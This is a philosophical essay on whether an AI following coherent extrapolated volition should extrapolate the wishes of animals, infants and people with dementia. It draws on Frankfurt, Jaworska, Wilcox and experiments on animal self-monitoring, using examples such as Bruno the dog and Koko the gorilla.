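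The post is right that our circumstances shape our wishes, but Fred, unlike Bruno, takes part in what happens to him. At each stage he can consider a new argument in light of what he already thinks, and accept or reject it. Yudkowsky jokes that he could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" if it imagined Fred replaced with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves, but he thinks Fred would object. Bruno could not object if the AI replaced him with a dog that has opinions about greed.

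A reader commenting on Arbital's article proposed giving the improved self only the knowledge and skills that you could have obtained yourself with enough time and resources. The reader was worried about the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfected version of you might find your actual life so hopeless that it would recommend your death. Within this limit, Fred could still learn a great deal and reconsider his hatred as he went along. Bruno could spend a thousand years as a dog, learn everything about Tess's moods, and never form an opinion of his own greed, so the clause would again have no effect on him.

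Moret also discusses whether an improved creature would still be the same individual. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version of itself. Moret answers that changing a model replaces nobody. He adds that even real enhancements could preserve someone's identity if they happened gradually and the person kept her old memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. On one account he uses, a human would also have to choose each step freely. Animals can't do this, so for them he accepts the weaker condition that the process should not undermine their control over their lives.

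This may be enough to show that an improved Bruno would still be Bruno. But a less greedy Bruno and a Bruno who cared less about Tess could both keep his memories and most of his attachments. Both would pass the test of identity equally well, so the AI can't use it to work out which of them he would have wished to be.

### How far away an improved dog is

Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard its result would be to explain. By that measure, some extrapolations are short even for a dog. You can show Bruno that his bone is in the other corner of the garden, even though you can't tell him. But you have no way to show him that he would rather be less greedy. If his improved self wished that, the real Bruno would find the wish completely incomprehensible, so the extrapolation is a long one. Yudkowsky warns that extrapolating a wish to be a better person may add considerable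 distance even for humans.

The more distant an extrapolated wish is, the less influence it should have, and a wish for an action should lose influence faster than a wish against one. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

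The same rule would limit the damage from strange wishes. According to Arbital, extrapolated animals "might have really damn weird preferences". In its example, the animals outvote humanity and choose a world in which they rule as God-Emperors over other animals that suffer. This is a demand for one very specific future, made at a very long distance, so by Yudkowsky's earlier standard it should have little influence. Moret agrees that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but he doesn't think our ignorance justifies leaving squirrels out.

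The danger also depends heavily on what the AI does to its models. A squirrel that only knew where all the nuts were would not want to be a God-Emperor. It would first have to understand what it could become, and the AI would have to give it that understanding. So an AI that added ordinary facts and left W empty would avoid most of the problem.

A "don't" from an improved version of a dog is a less reliable warning than one from an improved version of a person. Yudkowsky gives weight to distant warnings because they predict regret, like Fred's horror at his earlier self. The improved Bruno would regret eating Tess's dinner, but the real Bruno never will unless somebody changes him to match.

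Another problem is that the AI has to decide which desires to count before it works out what the extrapolated creature wants. Bruno as he is can't say whether to count his greed, and asking the improved Bruno relies on improvements that Bruno never asked for. With Fred, the AI could ask both the present man and the man he would become, and check that both want his hatred left out. Their agreement would be some evidence that the procedure was "consistent under reflection", as Yudkowsky wants. With Bruno, the AI would have only the improved version's answer and nothing to compare it with.

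### Changing the dog itself

So far, the AI has changed only its models, but it would also act on the results. If it decided that the better Bruno didn't want Tess's dinner, it might alter the real Bruno. A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* imagined designing a utopia for dogs by making them immortal and more intelligent, and removing the dominance hierarchy from their psychology so that they became completely egalitarian. The commenter admitted that this disregards what dogs want, which is to be the alpha dog and to gorge on raw meat forever, but thought the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Someone replied that not complaining afterwards is different from willingly choosing the change. The reply is right, because removing a dog's wish to be the alpha also removes its reason to complain.

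Wilcox (2022), in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*, argues that changing a dog's desires could harm it even if it ended up just as happy. He agrees with Frankfurt that animals can't reflect on their desires, so he can't use the usual explanation that brainwashing people is wrong because it undermines their autonomy. He also rejects the view that changing animals' desires harms them by leading them away from their natural way of life. That view doesn't account for how much individual animals differ. On that view, harm also depends only on which desires an animal ends up with, whereas Wilcox thinks the way the change happens can be harmful.

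Wilcox's explanation begins with how animals normally come to want things. An animal has a sensation, forms a belief about it, including whether it is pleasant, and then forms a desire. Its choices affect which sensations it has. If it bites into a sour fruit, it can spit the fruit out and look for another. So it has some control over what it comes to want, and its desires are partly its own. If someone drugs a dog or operates on its brain so that it wants a walk only once a week, the new desire bypasses this process. An animal conditioned with inescapable shocks still forms beliefs about its sensations, but it can't withdraw from them. In both cases, Wilcox says, the animal loses control over how its desires form and has less ownership of the ones that result.

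Wilcox offers this as a first sketch. He claims only that there is some harm, which other considerations might outweigh, and he admits that the account doesn't explain what is bad about addiction in animals. The account also rests heavily on his intuition that a painless operation on a sleeping wild animal would harm it even if the animal never noticed and was just as satisfied afterwards. A reader who doesn't share this intuition has little reason to accept the rest. But Wilcox does describe how a desire can belong to an animal that has no opinion about it, which Frankfurt doesn't.

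By this standard, operating on Bruno to remove his desire for Tess's food would harm him even if his improved model had asked for it, because Bruno played no part in forming the model's wishes. Moret's procedure avoids this harm as long as the AI changes only models. But Moret worries that sufficiently detailed simulations of animals might be sentient. If the model of Bruno were sentient, giving it new wishes might harm it in the way Wilcox describes.

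Wilcox does not object to ordinary training with rewards. He would teach his own dog to walk calmly on the lead by offering a biscuit, which the dog is free to refuse. Bruno's owner could teach Bruno to stay by his own bowl in the same way. Bruno might then come to want the biscuit more than Tess's dinner, through experiences he could have walked away from, but the decision that he ought to steal less would still be his owner's.

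## Infants and people with dementia

A six-month-old baby wants milk, warmth and her mother but, like Bruno, presumably has no wishes about those desires. Frankfurt counted very young children as wantons, along with animals. Yet CEV's extrapolation base includes every living human, including newborn babies and people whose dementia has destroyed the wishes they once had about themselves.

### Rescuing an infant

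Yudkowsky discusses infants in reply to people who would prefer an AI that granted each person's own wish. Such an AI would extrapolate each infant's wishes separately and act on the result. He worries about what this would do to infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease, whose minds might lack the moral and social complexity to want what most adults would call rescue.

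For an infant, rescue means growing up. An AI guided only by the infant's wants might make her far better at getting milk and warmth, turning her into a super-infant who never became an ordinary human being. Yudkowsky remarks that only "genes and human parents" have the idea that infants are destined to become humans. On his account, then, a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, just as Bruno has no wish to be less greedy.

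Under CEV, the AI would also take everyone else's wishes into account. Most people, once extrapolated, would probably want babies to grow up, and their agreement could protect a baby's development even though she has no wish for it herself. Yudkowsky isn't sure that they would be right. People of the thirty-second century might ask who we are to judge a super-infant's choices. Or they might require immature minds to develop, so that a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. He wants humanity to begin by deciding together because it could later hand control to individuals, whereas an AI that began with separate individual wishes could never reverse that choice.

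This is a reason to let other people's wishes count in a baby's life, but not to extrapolate the baby, since other people could protect her even if her own wants were left out. Arbital's article relies on the same kind of protection when it leaves animals out of the base.

### Why the base includes them

Arbital gives separate reasons for including very young children, grouping them with uncontacted tribes and frozen patients whom medicine might one day revive. None of them can support or oppose the project now. But ignoring living people because they are powerless seems worse than ignoring the dead, and these people will be present in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if they were left out. Including everyone alive also keeps the boundary simple. The article calls this a Schelling boundary, an obvious choice that people can settle on without much bargaining.

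These reasons are about fairness and keeping the peace, and none requires a child to be able to reflect. Some also apply to animals. Dogs are alive and powerless, many will be present in the future, and some owners would take offence on their behalf. Arbital answers that other mammals don't sponsor the project and can't get angry with people who seize control of the world. A baby can't do these things either, but her parents can, so the argument depends on how much trouble other people would make for her sake.

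The simple boundary is the best reason for treating babies and dogs differently, though a reader commenting on the article doubts the boundary is as obvious as it seems. Someone else might propose giving equal weight to every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate, or to every human who has ever lived. Even if the boundary settled the argument, it would do so because people found it easy to accept, not because everyone inside it had an ability that everyone outside it lacked.

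So having wishes about oneself can't be the requirement for including a human in the base. An AI that extrapolated only humans would still need a rule for people with no such wishes, and whatever rule it used would also work for Bruno.

### When children notice that they are unsure

Children begin to monitor themselves early. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (Beran, Decker and colleagues, 2012) adapted the monkeys' decline option for children who were about four and a half on average. The children handed out presents at a birthday party for two mice, giving the bluer ones to a boy mouse and the pinker ones to a girl mouse. The wrapping paper came in 20 shades from pure blue to pure pink. Children saw a happy face after a right answer and a sad face after a wrong one. A child who didn't know which mouse should get a present could give it to a helper, who always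 passed it on to the right one. Each child got a sticker for every five presents, however well she did.

The researchers tested 22 children and analysed the results of 17, leaving out three who had tried an early version of the task and two who stopped soon after starting. The children made the most mistakes and asked for help most often on shades near the middle of the range. Fifteen of the 17 asked for help on at least a tenth of their trials. The children used help less efficiently than adults and monkeys usually do, because they asked for it across roughly the middle third of the shades and not just on the hardest ones.

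The simpler explanations of the animal experiments apply here as well. A child might have sent anything purplish to the helper, as the rats may have declined any noise that seemed medium. The helper was available on every trial, so the researchers couldn't compare forced answers with chosen ones. They also pooled the children's results. With about 76 trials and 20 shades, an average child saw each shade fewer than four times, which is too few to show how well any one child's requests matched her mistakes. However, the experimenters told the children to use the helper if they didn't know, an instruction nobody can give a monkey. A child who understood it had some reason to think about what she knew.

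Beran and colleagues also cite evidence that children of two and a half can indicate whether they know what a word means. In one memory task, children of three and a half could skip items but were later tested on all of them. They did better on the items they had not skipped. By five, children report more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. But young children tend to be overconfident, and third-graders are better than first-graders at predicting what they will recognise. The researchers suspect that many tests make children seem less able than they are by requiring them to put their uncertainty into words.

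If self-monitoring determined which creatures belong in the base, some macaques would have a stronger claim than some four-year-olds, and a six-month-old's claim would be doubtful. Nobody proposes using self-monitoring to decide which humans to include.

These experiments also test what children know, not what they want to want. A girl who asks for mittens at bedtime so that she won't suck her thumb is acting somewhat like Ainslie's pigeons, which pecked a key to block a later temptation. She might only want to please her parents. But a child who can talk may also be able to tell us that she wishes she didn't want to suck her thumb.

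### Mrs Rogoff's kitchen

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that carers should follow the wishes a patient expressed before developing dementia, both for the patient's good and out of respect for her autonomy. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of his reasoning but disputes a premise in each of these two arguments. Dworkin thinks patients with dementia can no longer form *critical interests*, which are interests in what makes a life good and not just in what feels pleasant, but Jaworska thinks some can. According to Oxford University Press's discussion questions on her article, she holds that a person can value something without having a conception of her life as a whole.

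One of Jaworska's examples is Mrs Rogoff, who had been an excellent cook and was proud of it. Packard (2023) retells the case in *Marginal Agents*, a student essay on Jaworska's work. In her early eighties Mrs Rogoff had dementia, and her housekeeper, Fran, took over the cooking. This always upset Mrs Rogoff, so Fran found small tasks for her to do in the kitchen. Packard contrasts losing the cooking with missing a favourite television programme, which would also disappoint Mrs Rogoff but would not threaten her idea of who she was.

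Mrs Rogoff may have been distressed because she missed an old routine, as a dog gets agitated when it misses its usual walk. It would help to know whether she minded guests praising Fran's soup, since a broken routine wouldn't explain that. Dworkin could reply that her pride in her cooking began long before her illness, so it doesn't show that she could still form a new critical interest. But if she still held the old one, her carers had a reason to respect it.

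In *Caring and Internality*, Jaworska (2007) objects that Frankfurt's later work on what people care about still makes caring depend on the ability to reflect on our own motives. She argues that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things without this kind of reflection, and that what they care about is *internal*, meaning that it is truly theirs, unlike the unwilling addict's craving.

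On Packard's view, someone who cares about her father is happy when things go well for him, is sad when he suffers, and treats him as important. She might be a bystander to a craving, but she can't be one to this attitude. Packard gives the example of Amanda, a two-year-old who might share her toys because sharing is fun, or because she cares about her friends and knows it will make them happy. Only in the second case does her wish to share express something she cares about.

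Packard reports a further argument from Jaworska: people sometimes discover that they care about something, which they couldn't do if caring required them to have endorsed it already. But Frankfurt allows that we may be unaware of our second-order desires, so someone might discover that she had endorsed her love for her father all along. The examples of children and patients are better evidence against Frankfurt, provided that we agree that they care.

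If Jaworska is right, the clause may still apply to Mrs Rogoff even if she has no second-order desires. Yudkowsky writes of "parts of ourselves that we would change", which could include abilities as well as desires. A model of Mrs Rogoff that could cook again would be more the person she wished she was. The AI could also examine her past, as it examines the history of Fred's mind. But suppose that before her illness she had said she would hate to end up peeling carrots and thinking herself a cook, and that she is now happy doing just that. On Dworkin's view the earlier wish should probably prevail, but on Jaworska's her present pride in her work also has a strong claim.

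### Whether an animal can care

If caring doesn't require reflection, some animals might be capable of it. *Five Theses About Caring*, a philosophical paper, argues that caring is a distinct psychological state that humans share with some animals and that can't be reduced to belief, desire or emotion. On this view, caring about something is also a way of valuing it. If this is right, Watson was too quick to say that brutes have no values.

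To care about Tess in the sense Packard describes, Bruno would have to be happy when things went well for her and sad when they didn't. Moping while she is at the vet wouldn't be enough evidence, because he might only miss her company. It would be better evidence if he also moped when she was hurt but still lying beside him. A Eurasian jay that brings his mate the larvae she wants may know something about her appetite, but that doesn't show whether he cares how she feels.

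Jaworska is trying to describe what is characteristic of human persons, so she would not want her account to cover most animals. Such a line is hard to draw. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Julie Tannenbaum, describes the common view that infants and cognitively impaired people have full moral status. It surveys theories that try to explain this without giving most animals the same status, and suggests that none fully succeeds.

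Caring would make Bruno more than a bundle of appetites and strengthen the case for taking his wants seriously, but it wouldn't give the clause a direction. Mrs Rogoff cares about being a cook, which is a way she wants to be. Bruno would care about Tess, and an AI could infer from this that he wants her to be well, but not that he wants to be a better companion to her.

### The adult an infant will become

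A baby has no wishes about herself yet, but most babies will later. When nobody can predict the course of humanity, Yudkowsky wants the AI in CEV to leave options open and wait for people to decide. It could do the same for a baby by keeping her fed and safe until she is old enough to say what sort of person she wishes she were.

The AI could also model the baby as an adult now, but her wishes would then depend on the upbringing it imagined, much as the improved Bruno's would depend on the improvements. It could instead let her grow up. Bruno is already an adult dog, and he still wouldn't have an opinion about his greed if the AI waited ten years.

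Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) use development to explain why a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar mental abilities. The baby can take part in a "person-rearing relationship" with the adults who raise her, which changes what her activities are and how much they are worth. Her babbling, for example, can be part of learning to talk with her mother. This fits Yudkowsky's remark about genes and parents, because the parents are the ones who have the grown woman in mind. The relationship may explain why we should treat the baby differently from the dog, but it doesn't mean that the baby wants to grow up.

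The appeal to growing up also doesn't help with someone in the last stages of dementia. Hirsch (2023) thinks that some young children and some patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease have early or partial forms of autonomy, which express what is important to them and differ from mere desires, but she doesn't say this of the late stages. Hershenov (2016), in a paper for University Faculty for Life, an advocacy group, avoids the problem by tying moral status to the healthy life that a being is designed to live. On this view, we have a reason to cure a woman with advanced dementia if we can, because she has lost something that belongs to a healthy human life, while a dog that never reflects on its desires has lost nothing. But a being's design isn't a wish of its own either, so if the AI restored the woman's mind because that is how human minds ought to work, it would be following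 a standard from outside her, as it would if it made Bruno less greedy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes another attempt, by Russell DiSilvestro. He argues that all human beings have at least the capacity to acquire the mental capacities that matter, because some future technology might provide them even to the most severely impaired. He says most animals lack this capacity because the technology would alter them too much. Moret's arguments about identity count against this distinction between humans and animals. If a gradual improvement could leave Bruno the same dog, he too has the capacity to acquire the ability to reflect.

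Some people have been so severely impaired since birth that they may never have formed a wish about themselves, and they never will without a technology that makes it possible. An AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would still count their wants.

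## Whether partial self-monitoring gives the clause a hold

Nobody would exclude a baby from the extrapolation base for having no wishes about herself, so animals without such wishes could belong there too. But if some animals did have them, the AI could treat those animals as it treats Fred, and change its model of an animal according to that animal's wishes about itself.

The experiments on self-monitoring suggest an argument that some animals have them:

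1. Some animals monitor how certain they are.
2. An animal that monitors its certainty represents its own mental states.
3. An animal that represents its own mental states can be for or against them.
4. So some animals can have wishes about themselves, and the clause can apply to them.

### From certainty to a wish

The evidence that animals monitor their certainty is good. Macaques and rats decline tests when their memory is weak, and a drug applied to a particular part of a macaque's frontal cortex impairs its bets on its memory but not the memory itself. In *Animal Self-Awareness*, the philosopher David DeGrazia also describes a dolphin that passed on difficult trials, though it hesitated first and may have used that hesitation as a cue.

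Perner and Carruthers dispute that such an animal represents its own mental states, since it could act on its uncertainty without thinking about being uncertain. DeGrazia accepts the distinction but thinks many animals have what he calls introspective awareness, an awareness of their own states. He points out that monkeys who learned to decline trials in one perceptual task could immediately do so in others, and in memory tasks. He also takes the rats' difficulty in learning to decline as a sign that the monkeys were doing something more advanced. That contrast is weaker now that all nine rats in the odour experiment have learned to decline.

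DeGrazia also bases an argument on memory. He thinks a gorilla that recalls a beating must recognise the recollection as a memory, or the recollection would be useless. But it would be useful as long as it represented the beating as past and the attacker as dangerous, because the gorilla could then avoid the attacker without thinking about its own memory.

His argument about hunger matters more for the clause, because hunger involves a desire. He supposes that a newborn baby at first feels pain without being aware that she feels it. Later she discovers that her hands and feet are part of her, and that she is a separate being who can be hurt. From then on, he thinks, she will ordinarily be aware of having her pains and her hunger. He believes that mammals, birds and reptiles also have this sense of their own bodies, so awareness of being hungry would be very common.

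This is an inference without experimental support. A baby who notices that the pain is in *her* foot has learned something about her body. She would need a further thought to see the pain as a state she is in and could be without. A smoker needs a similar thought to want to be rid of her craving.

Even if monkeys do represent their uncertainty as uncertainty, it doesn't follow that they are for or against any of their desires. The wanton addict, for example, may know that he craves the drug. At most, a monkey that monitors its memory might dislike having forgotten a picture and wish it remembered. If an AI applied the clause to that wish, the model of the monkey would remember the picture and choose correctly. But the AI could get the same result by adding the missing fact under "knew more". The wish would also give the AI no reason to make the monkey less greedy or less afraid.

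### What an ape that looks first does support

The "knew more" condition does gain some support from these experiments. An AI could apply it to any animal that wants something, but the animal, like some people, might not care what a better-informed version of itself would choose. An ape that bends down to look into a tube has shown that, at least in this case, it prefers to choose with the information. An AI that works out which tube the ape would choose if it knew where the food was is only completing the ape's own attempt to make an informed choice.

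Apes look for missing information about where a tool is and what it is like, as well as about food in tubes, according to Subias and colleagues. In another study they describe, experimenters asked language-trained chimpanzees to name an item in an opaque box, and the chimpanzees checked inside before answering when they didn't know what it was.

In all these cases, the information helped with something the ape was already trying to do. Nobody has shown that an ape wants to know how its behaviour affects its companions in the long run, and Bruno the dog never tried to find out why Tess avoids him in the evenings. An AI that gave an animal's model every relevant fact would go well beyond what the animal had looked for. This is a smaller problem than the one with the clause, because Bruno's wants determine what he would do with the fact.

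The later wording of CEV also covers self-monitoring, since Arbital lists "better knowledge of itself" among the ways to extrapolate a mind. The macaques bet too much or too little because of a picture's contrast. A model of such a monkey with accurate knowledge of its own memory would ignore the contrast, bet high when it was right, and earn more food. It would still want the same food, and nothing suggests that it would, like the campaigner against green shoes, find something in itself to object to.

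### A hold on one desire

Someone could accept all this and still defend the weaker claim that a few animals have wishes about one or two of their own desires. An AI would act on such a wish and leave the animal's other desires alone, as it would with the shopper and his snacks. So a chimpanzee would not have to examine its whole character for the clause to apply to it.

The wish also would not have to come about as it does in humans. *Autonomy in chimpanzees* (2014) argues that chimpanzees can act autonomously even though their psychological mechanisms differ from ours, and they might likewise oppose a craving through different mechanisms. The feelings of uncertainty that Proust describes suggest how. A craving might come with a similar feeling that it is getting in the way, and the animal might act on this feeling to weaken the craving. Its self-representation would be partial, but it would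 include the relevant part, the craving.

The chimpanzees that played with toys while sweets piled up are the best case. Suppose that one of them, Mara, really does play in order to weaken her craving. Here are her desires, with invented strengths, in the notation used for Fred and Bruno:

| Mara's desire | Strength now | Strength she wishes it had while she waits | Strength after the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
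| To take the sweets now | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| To have the full pile later | 5 | No wish | 5 |
| To be near her sister | 4 | No wish | 4 |
| To drive off a rival | 6 | No wish | 6 |

The extrapolated Mara waits for the full pile, which could affect how the AI treats the real Mara. A keeper who locked the container until it was full would be helping Mara do what she wanted if she wished to wait, but overruling her for her own good if she didn't.

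Nothing else would change. The extrapolated Mara would still drive off her rival, and the AI could not infer that she would like to be gentler or more patient in general. The AI would also have to apply the wish only while she is waiting. If it reduced her desire for sweets on every occasion, she would also lose interest in the full pile, which was the reason for the wish.

Mara's wish would also disappear easily, because she wants a weaker craving as a way to get more sweets. If the AI gave her the full pile at once, she would have no temptation to resist and no further use for a weaker craving. But Fred would still wish that he hated nobody even if Steve moved to another island and Fred never saw him again, because his wish is about the sort of person he is.

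The experiment gives some reason to think that the chimpanzees' wish, if they had one, was like this. A chimpanzee that minded the craving would have had a reason to distract itself whenever it could see the sweets. Yet most of them played less when the sweets were in view but out of reach. Perhaps they craved the sweets less when they couldn't have them. If not, they seem to have minded losing the sweets rather than craving them.

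A weak wish is also different from weak evidence of a wish. If Mara wished only slightly that she craved sweets less, the AI could give the wish a small effect. But suppose there is a 10% chance that she has the wish described in the table and a 90% chance that she has none. The AI should not average the two cases, which would give her craving a strength of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.5, because Mara would not want that strength in either case. It should consider the cases separately and look for something that suits both, such as giving her the full pile straight away.

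### Apes that learned to sign

An ape that could tell us about itself would be a stronger candidate than Mara. DeGrazia discusses the bonobo Kanzi, the gorilla Koko and the orangutan Chantek, who all learned some human language. He asks whether they had a *narrative identity*, an awareness of one's own life as something like a story, with detailed memories, values, relationships and plans. Humans usually begin to have one at three or four. A creature with a narrative identity could regret what it had done and care about how its story continued, so it might well wish to be different.

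DeGrazia calls the three apes "fairly promising candidates" if the reports of their abilities are representative. He leaves the question open for them, for apes without language, and for dolphins and whales. He suggests, for example, that a chimpanzee might plan to topple the dominant male with an ally's help. Such a plan would show that the chimpanzee could imagine its own future, but the animal would want a higher rank, not different desires.

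Koko provides the most relevant evidence. The day after she bit a companion, she reportedly signed "sorry bite scratch" and "wrong bite", and explained that she had been mad at her companion. Another time, when she was angry, she signed "red mad gorilla". If the reports are accurate, she could recognise her own anger, connect it with something she had done, and condemn that act. Her remorse looks like a simple version of Fred's horror at his earlier self.

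But she said that the *bite* was wrong, and mentioned her anger only to explain it. People often offer anger as an excuse, and someone who says "I only hit him because I was angry" might think the anger was justified. To apply the clause to Koko's anger, an AI would need to know that she wished she got angry less often, and she is not reported to have signed that. She may have been sorry because she cared about her companion, which on Jaworska's account would not require her to reflect on her motives. Or she may have learned that people expected those signs after a bite.

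Her signs might also have been insincere. Chantek sometimes signed "dirty", as if he needed the bathroom, when he wanted to play with the washing machine. An ape that signed "I want to be good" might only want what it usually got for signing that. We have the same problem with people, but we can question them at length and check whether their answers match what they do.

In stricter tests of his understanding, Kanzi followed spoken English through headphones, so he could not rely on gestures, and he could tell "Pour the coke into the milk" from "Pour the milk into the coke". He might have understood a simple question about himself. In 2026, Bastos and Krupenye reported in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* that he could also keep track of things that weren't there, such as where pretend juice was after someone pretended to pour it. They explain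 this by *secondary representations*, which allow a mind to consider possibilities separately from what is real.

A smoker needs a similar ability to imagine herself without her craving, but Kanzi had to imagine juice in a cup, not a change in himself. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* points out that he followed a pretence that humans had begun, and the study didn't show that he could invent one. The psychologist Paul Harris, who was not involved in the study, thinks it would be a big leap to compare him with two-year-old children, who routinely pretend to drink from empty cups.

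Nobody can now find out whether Kanzi could imagine being different, because he died in March 2025, aged 44. According to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026), the researchers hope to study apes that grew up with less human contact and language training. That would also help because if an ape raised by people said it wished it were gentler, it might have taken the wish from its carers. Children take many of their wishes from their parents too, but they can later question those wishes.

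### What the clause could do with each kind of evidence

Some of the evidence in the table below concerns self-control rather than self-monitoring. Miller and colleagues mention a female chimpanzee that learned to stay away from hidden food when a dominant male could take it. Birds that store food must also hold back from eating it. In both cases one desire may simply outweigh another. The third column gives the most generous reasonable interpretation of each result.

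| Evidence | Animals | What it shows at most | What the clause could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a test or betting on an answer | Macaques, rats, some jays | The animal knows how sure it is | Nothing, since the animal has no view about a desire |
| Looking before choosing | Apes, macaques, scrub jays | The animal wants to know where the food is | Nothing that "knew more" would not do |
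| Holding back from food | A chimpanzee, birds that store food | The animal can put one desire ahead of another | Nothing |
| Storing food for a later appetite | Jays | The animal has some idea of a desire it will have later | Nothing, since it does not prefer one appetite to the other |
| Blocking a later temptation | Three pigeons | The animal wants not to act on a later preference | Discount that preference in that choice |
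| Playing with toys beside sweets | Chimpanzees | The animal wants a craving to be weaker for a while | Weaken that craving while the animal waits |
| Following a pretence | Kanzi | The animal can consider something that isn't so | Nothing without a wish about itself |
| Signing about anger and a bite | Koko | The animal regrets an act and knows that anger led to it | Reduce the anger, but only if the animal also regrets being angry |

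The clause could apply to the pigeons and the chimpanzees, but discounting and learning offer simpler explanations of their behaviour. Whether it applies to Koko depends entirely on a few reported signs.

### Missing a wish and inventing one

An AI applying the clause to animals could overlook a wish that an animal has, or attribute to it a wish that it doesn't have.

Overlooking an animal's wish about its own desires could be a serious mistake. If Koko hated her own rages, an AI that missed this would give full weight to whatever she wanted during a rage, and might act on desires she wished she didn't have. Moret argues that an AI should include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because some chance of harm is worse than none. One could similarly argue that the AI should act on any such wish an animal might have.

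The argument works better for including animals than for guessing their wishes. A being either belongs in the base or doesn't, but it might have any number of wishes. Bruno might wish he were less greedy, or that he cared less about Tess. If any chance of a wish were enough, the AI would have to act on both, even though they conflict.

It helps to ask how likely a wish must be before the AI should act on it. Let *p* be the chance that the animal has the wish, *m* the harm of overlooking it if it does, and *n* the harm of acting on it if it doesn't. Acting on the wish does less harm on average when

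*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *n*

which means that *p* has to be greater than *n*/(*m* + *n*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the wish must be more likely than not. If inventing a wish is three times as bad as missing one, the chance must be above 75%. None of the evidence about animals comes near that for a wish about what sort of creature to be.

Inventing a wish for an animal will often be a worse mistake than missing one. If the AI misses a wish, the animal still has its other wants, and the AI can still add knowledge to its model and correct the mistake if better evidence turns up. If the AI invents a wish, it replaces some of the animal's actual desires with ones it chose. That mistake is harder to notice, because the improved model will contain the invented wish and so will be consistent with the result.

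Animals also lack the protection of being able to dispute claims about what they really want. Yudkowsky warns that humans have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He thinks that in everyday life a helper should go no further than a friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Bruno can refuse a biscuit or pull on the lead, but he can't understand or object to the claim that deep down he would like to be a better dog. The people most likely to make that claim would also benefit if he stopped stealing food.

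Letting the animal act on the wish itself may avoid both mistakes. Mara's keepers could leave toys beside the sweets and add a button, like the pigeons' extra key, that locked the container until it was full. She could use these if she wanted help against her craving, and if she didn't, nobody would have changed her desires or taken away her sweets. The keepers could also sometimes stop the sweets from falling, so that she gained nothing by waiting, and give her a second button that took the container out of sight for an hour. If she pressed it even though she would lose the sweets already in the container, and did so when she was hungry and nothing else competed for her attention, she might be trying to escape the craving itself.
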